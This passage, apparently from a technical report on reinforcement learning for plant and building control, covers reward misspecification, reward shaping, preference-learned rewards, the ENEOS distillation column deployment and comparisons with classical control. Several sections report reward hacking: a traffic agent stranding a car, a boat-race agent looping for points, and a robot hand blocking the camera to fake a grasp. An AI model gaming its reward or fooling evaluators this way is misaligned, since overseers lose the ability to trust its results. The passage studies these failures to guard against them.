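A search of research papers found no accident in a live plant or building caused by a wrong reward. The search did not cover news reports or accident databases, which are more likely to record one. Learning controllers have also rarely run in real buildings, as *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* points out, so there have been few opportunities for such an accident.

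The live trials had milder problems. The learning controller in the Indiana house saved energy partly by keeping the rooms colder, and BCOOLER's reward left out the fans inside the buildings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), a controller trained only in a simulator heated a real home and kept it mostly within the comfort range, with limited violations. These controllers balanced comfort and energy imperfectly, which occupants can notice and correct. The trials therefore provide little evidence about rewards for processes where a single violation is dangerous.

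### Stronger controllers and wrong rewards

A reward may appear to work only because the controller is too weak to exploit its faults. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine deliberately wrong rewards in four simulators: road traffic, epidemic response, insulin dosing and a video game. They trained networks of different sizes on each reward and scored the results with a separate "true" reward.

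In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it dropped suddenly at a certain size. In one traffic simulation, the goal was to shorten journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a motorway with little disruption. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, leaving its passengers stuck, because this raised the average speed by letting the many cars on the motorway drive faster.

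Pan and colleagues divide such errors into three types, all of which can occur in a plant. A reward may include the right goals but weight them wrongly, as the reactor's does when λ is 10. It may measure the wrong quantity, such as speed instead of journey time, or cover only part of the system, as when a chiller's reward omits the fans.

Longer training and finer control, as well as larger size, made agents stronger. In the video game, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, more precise control of the cars' acceleration left the score about the same but made the true result worse. An engineer who installs a larger network, a finer valve or a faster control loop should therefore retest the old reward.

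The results also depend on what counts as the true reward. In the insulin case, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they defined the true goal as the lowest expected cost for a patient with little money. A doctor might prefer the larger network's treatment. The other four cases showed no harm. None of the nine involved an industrial process, so the study does not establish how often stronger plant controllers would exploit a wrong reward.

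Checking that a reward usually agrees with the real goal is not enough. In most of Pan and colleagues' cases, the reward and the goal were positively correlated even after training had exploited the difference between them. The researchers also tested detectors that compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy to identify bad policies. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

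Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used a trusted policy during training instead. They call a reward a reasonable stand-in if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the trusted policy visits. Reward hacking then means that optimising the stand-in gives a worse true result than the trusted policy achieves. To prevent it, they penalise the new policy for spending its time in different states and actions. The penalty depends on the chi-squared divergence

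χ² = Σ (new share)² / (trusted share) − 1

where the sum covers every combination of state and action, and each share is the fraction of time spent there, with later steps counting less.

In a simplified example that distinguishes only between time above and below the reactor's limit, the trusted policy spends 1 per cent of its time above. A new policy that spends 10 per cent of its time there has a divergence of about 0.8, and one that spends 40 per cent has about 15. The penalty becomes severe when a policy often visits states that the trusted one rarely visited.

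*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the penalty weight as σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the written reward and r is its correlation with the true one. The weight is 0.44σ at r = 0.9 and 0.87σ at r = 0.5, so the penalty keeps the policy closer to the trusted one when the written reward is less reliable.

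Laidlaw and colleagues improved the true reward in all their test environments, including three of the kinds Pan and colleagues used. But engineers at a plant can't calculate r without knowing the true reward. They would have to estimate r, perhaps by asking experts to score a sample of past operation. Staying close to a trusted policy also preserves its faults, so if the trusted policy wears out the valve, the new policy probably will too.

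### Separate limits and better hints

The λ example becomes simpler if the temperature limit is a constraint. An engineer can then specify that violations are allowed in 0.1 per cent of steps instead of guessing the right penalty. This violation rate determines the best average temperature, 343.8 kelvin, and a Lagrange multiplier would have to settle near 1,000 to produce it.

Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty from writing a reward to writing the limits. They are partly right, since the limits at the chiller plants were faulty, though still easier to discuss than penalties. A constraint also fails when its sensor drifts, and it doesn't prevent harms that nobody thought to limit.

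Another remedy, called reward shaping, is for rewards that come too rarely to learn from. Engineers often add smaller rewards for progress, but these can change the best policy. Suppose a reactor is 10 degrees from its target, and the controller earns 1 for each degree it moves closer, with no penalty for moving away. Going straight to the target earns 10. Moving back and forth between 10 and 6 degrees away indefinitely earns 4 every second step, a discounted total of about 201 at γ = 0.99.

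*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known reward failure in a boat-racing video game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. A trained controller found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there instead of finishing the race. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players, despite catching fire and crashing into other boats.

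Potential-based shaping prevents such loops. Engineers choose a function Φ (phi), called the potential, that is higher in better states, and add

F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to s′. Over a whole run, the added rewards are

[γ Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ [γ Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ² [γ Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term that follows it. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the starting state and not on the controller's actions. The shaping therefore changes the value of every policy from that state by the same amount, so it does not change which policy is best.

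For the reactor, let Φ be minus the distance from the target. Reaching the target in one step then earns 10 immediately and nothing afterwards. Staying 10 degrees away earns 0.1 at every step, which also totals 10, as does moving back and forth between 10 and 6 degrees. Only the timing differs, and the early reward for moving towards the target helps the algorithm learn sooner.

If a run can end, Φ has to be zero in the final state. Otherwise the total reward includes a leftover term that depends on where the run stops, which could again make a trip attractive to the controller.

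The simulated polymerisation reactor in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) similarly rewards the controller for reducing the error in temperature and concentration from one step to the next. An equal increase in the error later cancels that reward, so the controller gains almost nothing by alternately raising and lowering the error. The reward also includes a bonus for staying near the target and a penalty of 1,000 for a runaway. The paper describes a runaway as a temperature below −50 °C, although a runaway makes a reactor hotter. If the program contains the same condition, overheating does not trigger the penalty.

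Shaping cannot repair a wrong reward. It preserves the best policy under the written reward, even if that policy is to trip the plant.

### Review by engineers

Engineers can catch some reward faults before training by calculating the total reward for several ways of running the plant and checking that the ranking is sensible. These might include normal production, an immediate trip, all machines off and constant valve movement. In the shutdown example, comparing −50 for tripping with −100 for running on is enough to reveal the fault. The same check on the printed compressed-air formula would show that switching everything off scores best. The check covers only behaviour that engineers think of, and an optimiser may find something else.

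Engineers need measurements that are not part of the reward, both during and after training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises logging the real task results separately from the training reward. For the reactor, these could include laboratory results, maintenance costs and readings from a second temperature sensor. If the reward rises while one of them gets worse, the reward probably omits something.

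### Learning the reward from an expert's choices

An expert may recognise good operation without being able to write a formula for it. Gerold, Brandner and Lucia (2026), in *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback*, therefore used an expert's choices to train a reward for controlling a simulated bioreactor that makes penicillin. The controller sets the nutrient feed once a minute and must keep the concentration of microorganisms below 3.7 moles per litre so that they get enough oxygen.

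The expert compared pairs of ten-minute segments and chose the better one. A neural network then learned a reward r̂ for each step, using the formula

P(first segment preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r̂ over the two segments. If the sums are 2 and 1, the predicted probability of choosing the first is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the expert's actual choices as probable as possible.

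Gerold and colleagues collected 2,133 comparisons, some made by the expert and the rest by automatic rules drawn from the expert's habits. One rule rejected a segment that broke the limit when the other did not. The expert decided the harder cases, such as whether to prefer more penicillin now or more microorganisms to make it later.

They used the learned reward to improve a network that imitated an MPC controller imperfectly. For comparison, they used a hand-written reward (penicillin produced, minus penalties for changing the feed and breaking the limit) and a hybrid that added a learned correction to the hand-written one. For each reward they trained 25 networks and reported the best three, testing each from 100 starting conditions for 150 steps. The score in the table leaves out the penalty for breaking the limit.

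| Controller | Average scores | Violations in 15,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| MPC | 116.2 | 0 |
| Imitating network, before improvement | 96.4 | 3 |
| Hand-written reward | 108.9, 105.8, 104.2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Learned reward, 10-minute segments | 106.8, 106.5, 103.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Hybrid reward | 110.1, 104.3, 100.9 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Learned reward, 5-minute segments | 101.7, 99.2, 94.1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Learned reward, 20-minute segments | 101.4, 109.2, 111.5 | 0, 171, 283 |
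| Learned reward, mixed segments | 108.4, 108.3, 108.2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 112.2, 111.3, 109.7 | 1,857, 4,376, 1,575 |

The hybrid reward produced the best network without violations, but its three networks averaged 105.1, slightly below the 106.3 for the hand-written reward. The study therefore does not show that the expert's choices improved on a formula. None of the networks matched MPC, though they calculate each action much faster.

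Segment length had a clearer effect. A choice between two 20-minute segments does not show which minute broke the limit, so the network learned the limit's position poorly. Longer segments also showed how quickly penicillin was building up, so the expert preferred those with more microorganisms. The learned reward then favoured high concentrations, and two of the three networks went over the limit. Five-minute segments marked the limit more clearly but led the network to undervalue growth that would increase penicillin production later. A mixture of lengths gave consistently good scores without violations.

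Direct preference optimisation trains the policy to act more like the preferred segments, without a reward. Its best network scored 112.2 but broke the limit in about 12 per cent of steps. The excess was small, 0.016 moles per litre on average, because the policy settled just above the limit, whereas MPC settled just below it. This might be tolerable for a while if the limit protects the oxygen supply, but not if it prevents a runaway, in which case a separate constraint would still be necessary.

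Experts can also judge only what they see. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and judged whether it had grasped an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. An expert who compares graphs of temperature and output would likewise miss the worn valve, unless one of the graphs showed how often the valve had moved.

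## The ENEOS distillation column: from simulator to routine operation

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators spent six months judging a learning controller's recommendations for a distillation column before the controller moved a valve on its own. The column was in operation, whereas the expert in the penicillin study judged stretches of simulated operation. The controller has now run the column for more than four years.

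The controller uses FKDPP, the kernel-based algorithm described in "A simulated vinyl acetate plant: replacing plant data with a model". FKDPP is not deep RL, but engineers could hand control of a plant to a neural network in the same stages.

JSR owned the plant when its project with Yokogawa began in August 2020. ENEOS bought JSR's synthetic rubber business in April 2022, and the business became ENEOS Materials.

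### A task that operators did by hand

The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. It is heated by waste heat and by steam, which is more expensive. The liquid level in the column falls if too much boils off and rises if too little does, and swings in the level can spoil the product. Rain, snow or a change in the feed can upset the balance at any time. To hold the level, keep the butadiene pure and use as much waste heat as possible, the operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, day and night.

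Plant staff had already tried to automate the valves with the distributed control system (DCS), which runs the plant's ordinary control loops, and with advanced process control, which uses a process model to give PID loops their setpoints. Neither worked well enough, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an account of the project that includes interviews with plant staff. Yokogawa says that, in general, PID loops handle several simultaneous disturbances poorly, and advanced control struggles with rapid vaporisation or large changes in the feed. The account does not describe the earlier attempts in detail, so they may have failed because of poor tuning or a poor model.

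ENEOS Materials chose the column after looking for a task with frequent operator actions, a clear aim, useful data, and a real effect on stability, quality and energy use. The team did not want to replace PID or advanced control where they already worked. This account comes from Yoshiro Sakura, a manager in the company's production technology department, quoted in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a conference report that Yokogawa sponsored.

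The choice also made the project safer. The operators had run the column by hand that same week, so they could go back to doing so if the controller failed. But the choice also made success easier, because the controller only had to do better than people who adjusted two valves four times an hour.

### What each stage tested

Yokogawa built a model of the column in OmegaLand, a commercial plant simulator, using the plant's design information. According to Sakura, the team also used plant data. FKDPP then learned in the simulator, where its early random trials could not flood the real column or waste butadiene. The sim-to-real gap remained, and training in the simulator could not reveal a fault in the reward, because a policy that exploits a bad reward scores well there too.

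Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed FKDPP with Yokogawa, calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning. In Yokogawa (2023), he attributes the controller's reliability to the process control knowledge built into its reward. The companies' accounts do not give the reward formula, so outsiders cannot check how it weighs steam against product quality or whether it includes valve wear.

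Next, the team ran the trained controller on past operating data and examined what it would have done, including during past problems. This can expose obviously wrong responses, such as adding heat when the level is already falling. But recorded data cannot show how the column would have reacted to moves the operators did not make.

The team then gave the controller live measurements and asked experienced operators whether its instructions made sense. Live data can reveal faults that don't show in old records, such as a sensor that has drifted since then. If the engineers could not explain the controller's behaviour, or its energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training. Such a review can also reject a good idea because it is unfamiliar, as could the tests of BCOOLER's model. Some unfamiliar ideas evidently passed, because operators later said that the controller made valve moves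 that people would never think of.

### Six months of typing in the settings

For about six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. This was the first test of how the real column responded to the controller's recommendations. At one every 15 minutes, six months would give about 17,500, enough to show whether the simulator had reproduced the column's ordinary behaviour accurately. Sakura says the long review reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model.

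Because operators had to approve each recommendation, the test also could not show how the column would respond to any they rejected. If they rejected one in 20, that would be about 870 rejections in six months, including the moves that looked most dangerous. Under direct control, those moves would be carried out unless they broke a separate limit.

Rejections also prevent problems that the controller would otherwise have to correct. If it recommends too little heat and an operator corrects this, the level stays near its target. Under direct control, the level would rise and the controller would have to recover from its own mistake, perhaps in conditions it had encountered only in the simulator. A series of small errors can move a process far from familiar operation even if each recommendation looks reasonable.

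Manual entry may have changed the timing too. One operator told Yokogawa that FKDPP can work two valves at the same time, which a person cannot do. If the operators entered the two settings one after the other, the six months did not fully test moves that require changing both at once.

### Limits, alarms and the off switch

The controller began setting the valves directly on 17 January 2022. Rule-based limits restricted its actions, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. Operators could stop it at any time and return to ordinary DCS operation. The companies had also planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned.

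Each protection covers a different failure. A limit on a valve's position stops an extreme command, but a valve left too long at a permitted position can still drive the level the wrong way. An alarm on the level can catch that if someone responds in time, and if nobody does, the safety equipment has to act.

Yokogawa's announcement of the field test defines an interlock more narrowly than usual, as a mechanism that prevents start-up unless certain conditions hold. Such an interlock would not stop a column that is already running. However, the announcement also says that the control system works with emergency shutdown and fire protection systems, and staff said that the plant had its own safety instrumentation. These systems are useful only if a fault that causes the controller to make an error does not also disable them. For example, if the controller and a safety system read the same faulty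 level sensor, both can fail to detect that the column is overfilled.

During the first 35 days, operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. According to Sakura, they did not have to take over. But the calls suggest that six months of reviewing recommendations had not fully prepared them for watching the controller act alone. A plant that relies on operators as a safeguard should make clear that they can switch the controller off without asking.

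Switching the controller off is safe only if somebody can then run the column by hand, so this safeguard may weaken with time. In 2022, every operator had recent practice at manual control. After four years of automatic control, newer staff may have had very little, unless the plant trains them for it. The companies do not mention such training in their accounts.

### Results from the first month to the fourth year

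The first test ran for 35 days, until 21 February 2022. All of the column's product met specification, and the companies shipped it. Because the test took place in winter, it provided little evidence about operation in summer.

The controller ran for almost another year after a scheduled maintenance shutdown. Outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C between winter and summer, and the feed's composition changed daily. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. By 2026, it had been in use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, and Sakura reports no problems with the model. The section "Comparison with conventional control and the evidence for safety" covers how much a trouble-free record can prove.

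Published accounts differ slightly on what happened to the model at the 2022 shutdown. The companies' joint announcement of March 2023 says that the same AI model could remain in use after engineers had modified the plant, and presents this as evidence of robustness. Yokogawa's later account says that a new version of the model, with "even higher stability", began operating in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both can be true if the old version still worked and the engineers replaced it anyway. In that case, the new version produced most of the year's results, and there is little evidence that a model can handle changes to a plant without revision.

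The controller keeps the level within 5 per cent of its target. The plant's staff want to narrow this margin to about 2 per cent, and they were developing another version when Yokogawa interviewed them. If the new version does not work, they can return to the current one.

The best-known result is a 40 per cent reduction in steam use. According to a footnote in the 2023 announcement, this figure refers to the steam that the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level, and the corresponding carbon dioxide emissions. Later accounts, including Control Global's, report a 40 per cent cut in steam use without this qualification.

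The difference could be large. If a column uses 10 tonnes of steam an hour and 2 of those tonnes maintain the level, a 40 per cent cut in the 2 tonnes saves 0.8 tonnes an hour, or 8 per cent of the column's steam. The announcement gives no tonnages, so the true share could be higher or lower.

The baseline is manual control, and no published test compares the controller with a well-tuned MPC on the same column. A person who expects to return to a valve in 15 minutes may add extra steam in case the weather changes. Any automatic controller that acted more often could remove part of that margin. The announcement also does not specify which periods it compares or whether it adjusts for weather and production. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, alternated BCOOLER with the old rules from day to day.

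All these figures come from companies with an interest in the result. Yokogawa sells the controller, and ENEOS Materials has won attention within its group for using it. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry subsidised the field test. The figures may still be correct, and a manufacturer is unlikely to keep a controller for four years if it regularly spoils the product. But the long use is better evidence that the controller is worth having than that it saves a particular amount of steam.

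### Several agents at a gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger project at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several FKDPP agents control the acid gas removal unit. Such a unit washes natural gas with an amine solution, which absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide. Heating the solution with steam then drives these gases off so the plant can reuse it.

Engineer Live's *AI agency* describes a staged handover like the one at Yokkaichi. Engineers built a detailed simulator, trained the agents in it and tested them against a wide range of disturbances. They then introduced the agents one part of the unit at a time. Finally, they connected the agents to the existing CENTUM VP control system and left the plant's interlocks in place.

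Using several agents adds the risk that they will disturb each other. If one agent sends more amine to the washing section, the section that heats the amine has more to heat, and a second agent there will respond, which changes the conditions for the first. Two agents that each work well beside a human operator may still push each other into repeated swings once both are active. Introducing agents in stages limits the damage, but only the last stage tests all of them together. Engineer Live does not explain how the agents coordinate.

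Preliminary results show 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam use and about 5 per cent less electricity use. Operators also report steadier operation and fewer manual interventions. Engineer Live does not give the measurement period or the baseline, so these savings are weaker evidence than the four-year record at Yokkaichi.

Engineer Live also says that FKDPP needs no predefined model, although these agents learned in a simulator. It adds that the agents can adapt to situations outside their training, but Yokogawa says only that its controllers can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent".

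### AI control in CENTUM R7.02

Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM control system with AI functions as standard on 19 November 2026, according to its *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Plants had been able to buy FKDPP as a service for separate controllers since February 2023. Yokogawa (2025) reports that customers have installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems in over 100 countries since 1975. Many of those will be too old to run the new version without an upgrade.

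Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) explains that the new function uses an "AI control block" that runs in the field control station, the same computer that executes the PID loops. The block calculates its outputs from a model that FKDPP produced. Operators monitor the block from their usual screens, as they would a PID loop.

Before installation, FKDPP trains in repeated cycles on a simulator of the process, and the plant's owner evaluates the resulting model. Le Fil IA describes no learning after installation, which suggests that the block applies a fixed policy. Le Fil IA writes its articles with AI and publishes them without human review, so a buyer should confirm with Yokogawa that the policy is fixed.

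A fixed policy would match practice at Yokkaichi, where ENEOS supplied data on the controller's behaviour and Yokogawa used them to revise the model. Plant data improved the controller only through these revisions, which engineers could test before the new version operated any valves. This avoids the risk of exploration on the plant, but a fixed controller cannot correct itself as equipment fouls or sensors drift, so somebody has to notice the change and decide to retrain it. BCOOLER retrained its model every day and could adapt sooner, but each new model might contain new errors.

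A standard function removes much of the work of connecting a learning controller to a plant, but it does not supply the simulator. PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025) describes a Yokogawa procedure that may make the simulator easier to build. Software uses deep learning to build it from two years of the plant's records, and FKDPP then trains in it. At Yokkaichi, engineers had started from design information. A simulator learned from records may be wrong about valve settings that operators never tried, or have false peaks like the models that Dake and colleagues tested. A long period of manual entry is therefore more important at plants that use this procedure, although they may be tempted to shorten it because the product is easy to install.

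R7.02 also includes "AI estimation", which runs on a separate station. It estimates a concentration or a product's quality from temperatures, pressures and flows, and shows how much each measurement contributed. This could give a controller quality information sooner than a laboratory could. But if the AI control block used the estimate, one faulty temperature sensor could distort both the controller's actions and the quality reading that operators use to check them, so regular laboratory tests would still be necessary.

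In the European Union, the legal duties for such a block will depend on what happens when it fails. According to Le Fil IA, the AI Act classes safety components in water, gas, heating and electricity supply as high-risk but does not list chemicals or refining. Under amendments adopted in July 2026, a system that only optimises or automates a process is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Each site will therefore need a hazard analysis of the worst harm the block could cause through its valves and whether the interlocks would prevent it.

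## Comparison with conventional control and the evidence for safety

ENEOS Materials adopted a learning controller after PID loops and advanced process control had both failed to control its distillation column well enough. But most equipment already has a conventional controller that works. Before changing it, plant operators need to know whether deep RL would perform better and how much evidence of safety a trouble-free trial provides.

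*Applying Reinforcement Learning to Control Batch Processes* (2020) reports that studies of reinforcement learning for chemical processes usually did not compare it with traditional methods. In *Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning in Process Industries*, Paz Ramos and Busboom (2025) examined 62 reports, about half of them on process control, and found that most of the systems had run only in simulation, so field evidence is also scarce.

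### Four learning algorithms against a classical controller

*Deep reinforcement learning in applied control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2026) compares DDPG, TD3, PPO and TD-MPC2 with a classical method on four tasks. TD-MPC2 learns a model of the process, uses it to plan a few steps ahead, and estimates the rewards after that with a value function. The other three algorithms are model-free.

The classical method was linear quadratic integral control (LQI). It multiplies each measured state, and the accumulated error, by a fixed number and adds up the results to get the control action. Engineers calculate those numbers from a linear model of the process so that they minimise

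cost = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

Here x contains the states and the accumulated error, u is the control action, and Q and R weight x and u in the cost. Agyei and colleagues used the negative of this cost as the reward for all four learning algorithms and kept the same Q and R for every task.

The first task was controlling a simulated stirred-tank reactor whose output initially moves the wrong way after each control change. The second was positioning a mass by pushing another mass joined to it by a spring. The third was steering a simulated underwater vehicle, and the fourth was controlling the height of a real 27-gram quadrotor. Each algorithm trained five times from different random starting points, with 200,000 steps per run on the reactor. The main results come from the best of the five runs.

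The table compares LQI with TD3, the learning algorithm that Agyei and colleagues considered the most consistently reliable. Lower values are better in every column.

| Task | Controller | Settling time (s) | Overshoot | Squared error | Control movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | LQI | 7.7 | 0% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Reactor | TD3 | 3.3 | 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Two masses | LQI | 5.7 | 11.2% | 6.0 | 45.9 |
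| Two masses | TD3 | 7.9 | 0.3% | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| Underwater vehicle | LQI | 6.6 | 5.5% | 15.2 | 10.0 |
| Underwater vehicle | TD3 | 2.8 | 8.6% | 1.7 | 65.5 |
| Real quadrotor | LQI | 3.6 | 30.0% | 1.6 | 18.0 |
| Real quadrotor | TD3 | 3.0 | 21.7% | 1.8 | 6.4 |

Neither LQI nor reinforcement learning was better in every test. In the test with two masses, LQI tracked the target more accurately but changed the control input four times as much. On the underwater vehicle, TD3 had far less error than LQI but moved the rudder over six times as much. PPO was a better compromise there, with less than half of LQI's squared error and almost the same rudder movement.

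TD3's advantage over LQI on the reactor is less impressive than it looks. For a linear process without limits on its controls, LQI is by construction the best controller for its own cost, apart from details such as discounting. TD3's faster response therefore reflects a different balance between error and control effort, and an engineer could also speed up LQI by changing its weights. Agyei and colleagues acknowledge that their weights may not suit each task.

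The networks also had much smaller gain margins. A gain margin is how much more strongly than expected a process can respond before the control loop becomes unstable. On the two masses, LQI had a margin of 21 decibels, or a factor of about 11. The networks had margins between 1.4 and 2.9 decibels, so a response 18 to 39 per cent stronger than expected could make the loop unstable. Because the networks are nonlinear, their margins are only a guide to their behaviour near one operating point.

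### Disturbances, noise and real hardware

Agyei and colleagues repeated the simulated tasks with disturbances and measurement noise. On the underwater vehicle, the networks still tracked more accurately than LQI, but they moved the rudder more than ten times as much. In an industrial plant, that much movement could wear out a valve.

The harshest test required the vehicle to make a larger turn with limits on the rudder's angle and speed, and it included dynamics missing from the controllers' models. LQI went into unbounded oscillations, while all four networks stayed stable without having been trained for these conditions. The networks overshot the target by 20 to 58 per cent.

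Agyei and colleagues attribute LQI's failure to windup. While the rudder is at its limit, the accumulated error keeps growing, and the controller later overcorrects. Industrial PID loops commonly include a simple fix that stops the accumulation when the actuator reaches its limit, but the baseline apparently had none. The test therefore shows that networks can learn to cope with actuator limits, but not that they do so better than a conventional controller with this fix.

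All five controllers transferred from a simple linear simulation to the real quadrotor. The networks took two to four times as long to rise towards a new height as in simulation, while LQI took only 30 per cent longer. However, LQI's overshoot grew from 17 to 30 per cent, while the networks' overshoot fell.

Training was much less safe than the finished controllers. On the underwater vehicle, DDPG and TD3 each had just over 100 unstable episodes per training run, PPO had about 1,100 and TD-MPC2 about 4,000. Agyei and colleagues suggest PPO for safety-critical applications because its trained policy performed consistently, but they say that their study does not address safety. On a real process, any unstable episode could cause an accident, so their suggestion makes sense only for a network trained in simulation.

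The study concluded that in standard regulation tasks, the networks did not perform significantly better than simple feedback with a term for accumulated error. It did not test PID or MPC, the methods a plant would most likely use instead.

### The case for PID and MPC

MPC handles limits explicitly. If an engineer lowers a reactor's temperature limit from 378 to 375 kelvin, MPC uses the new limit in its next calculation. The engineer would have to retrain a network unless the limit was one of its inputs. Bloor and colleagues say that reinforcement learning still needs significant research before it can guarantee that it meets hard constraints in safety-critical systems.

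Conventional methods also need less data. A PID loop has only three main settings, and engineers can often find good values from a few tests. MPC needs a model, but a simple one may be enough. In the Google experiment by Lazic and colleagues, three hours of random exploration provided enough data for a usable model of a server floor.

Engineers can also use control theory to prove in advance that a conventional loop will settle. One tool is a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the controller reduces it at every step, the process must approach the target. Such proofs have long been central to MPC, whereas stability is usually not a major concern in reinforcement learning, according to *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The proofs depend on the model of the process, so leaving a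 side reaction out of the model can invalidate them.

Similar proofs are possible for some learning controllers. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method based on a control invariant set. From every state in such a set, at least one action keeps the process inside it. The controller uses the network's actions as long as they keep the process in the set. If an action would not, a supervisor starts further training, and if that finds no safe action, the controller takes one from a backup table. Like the safety filters for batch reactors, this method needs a model, in this case to calculate the set.

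Industrial practitioners have been sceptical for similar reasons. Badgwell and Bartusiak, in *A practitioner’s assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for industrial process control applications*, argue that a control technology must be intelligent, consistent and flexible, leave no lasting deviation from the setpoint, and be stable when its model is correct. They consider deep RL unlikely to replace PID or MPC, but see more promise in using it to tune controllers, advise operators during upsets, and manage disturbances that affect a whole plant, such as weather.

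### The case for deep RL

Deep RL is most attractive where engineers cannot easily model the process. Paz Ramos and Busboom point out that MPC models are often expensive to maintain. These models also may not work well across changing conditions. Bloor and colleagues describe a controller that regulates acidity in open-air algae reactors. It first imitated a PID controller, then learned from real operation every day, and it tracked its target better with less control effort.

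This argument is weaker when the network learns in a simulator, because the simulator is itself a model of the process. If the simulator is accurate enough to train a policy, MPC might also be able to use it. Deep RL still has an advantage if the simulator is too slow to run repeatedly during operation, or if it is a commercial program whose equations the optimiser can't access.

Deep RL also has a speed advantage because it does much of its computation during training, whereas MPC must finish each calculation before the next control deadline (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). The time needed for nonlinear MPC often has no upper bound. Each network in the study by Agyei and colleagues chose an action in less than a tenth of a millisecond. Such speed matters for a quadrotor, but much less for a server room where the controller acts every five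 minutes.

Deep RL can also account for effects that appear long after an action. To look a day ahead in five-minute steps, MPC would have to optimise 288 moves for each control, or 6,336 values for the 22 controls in one of the server rooms. A value function replaces most of that planning with a single estimate, although MPC can also use a learned estimate, as Li and Lee's controller does.

Many researchers therefore combine reinforcement learning with conventional control. In *Control-informed reinforcement learning for chemical processes*, a network with a built-in PID loop outperformed both ordinary deep RL and a PID loop with fixed settings on a simulated reactor. When engineers understand the process well, Bloor and colleagues recommend using reinforcement learning mainly to choose setpoints, while proven controllers keep the process stable. They see a larger role for model-free learning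 when the process is poorly understood.

### Making a comparison fair

A learning controller should be compared with a conventional one that engineers have tuned for the same goal. Suppose an old PID loop uses 100 units of energy, retuning would cut this to 92, and a network uses 88. The network saves 12 per cent compared with the old loop but only about 4 per cent compared with the retuned one, and the smaller figure is the gain from the network itself. Both controllers should also have the same measurements and forecasts, because otherwise the saving may come only from better information.

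Weather and load must match too. If cooling energy rises by 3 per cent for every degree outdoors, a test in a month that is 3 degrees cooler will show a saving of about 9 per cent even with the same controller. Running the two controllers on alternate days, as Luo and colleagues did at the chiller plants, largely removes this error. The test should also cover the whole system, because a controller can shift energy use to equipment outside the measured area, as Khabbazi and Kircher showed for heated buildings.

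Researchers should report every training run, not only the best. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.2 above it. In Agyei and colleagues' study, TD3 settled the underwater vehicle in 2.8 seconds in its best run but averaged 3.5 seconds. Engineers may reasonably install the best of several networks, but they should choose it with one set of tests and measure its performance with another, because part of its high score in the first set may be luck.

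The comparison should also include the cost of engineering work. For deep RL, this work includes building a simulator, cleaning records, writing the reward and investigating failed runs, while for MPC it includes building and maintaining the model. Mulayim and colleagues included an estimate of this cost in their test at the Indiana house.

In one of the server rooms run by Zhan and colleagues, the learned policy saved about 5 kilowatts, or roughly 44,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is worth $4,400. A few weeks of an engineer's time could cost more, so to pay for itself the system would need to work in many rooms with little extra effort.

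### What trouble-free hours prove

Even a fair comparison of performance says little about rare accidents. Suppose harmful events happen at random at a constant average rate of λ an hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is

P(no events) = exp(−λn)

If events occur independently at a constant rate of 3/n an hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is exp(−3), or about 5 per cent. At any higher rate, the probability is even lower. So after n hours without an event, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n an hour.

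| Hours without an event | Upper bound per hour | Upper bound per year |
|---|---|---|
| 840 (the first test at ENEOS) | 0.0036 | 31 |
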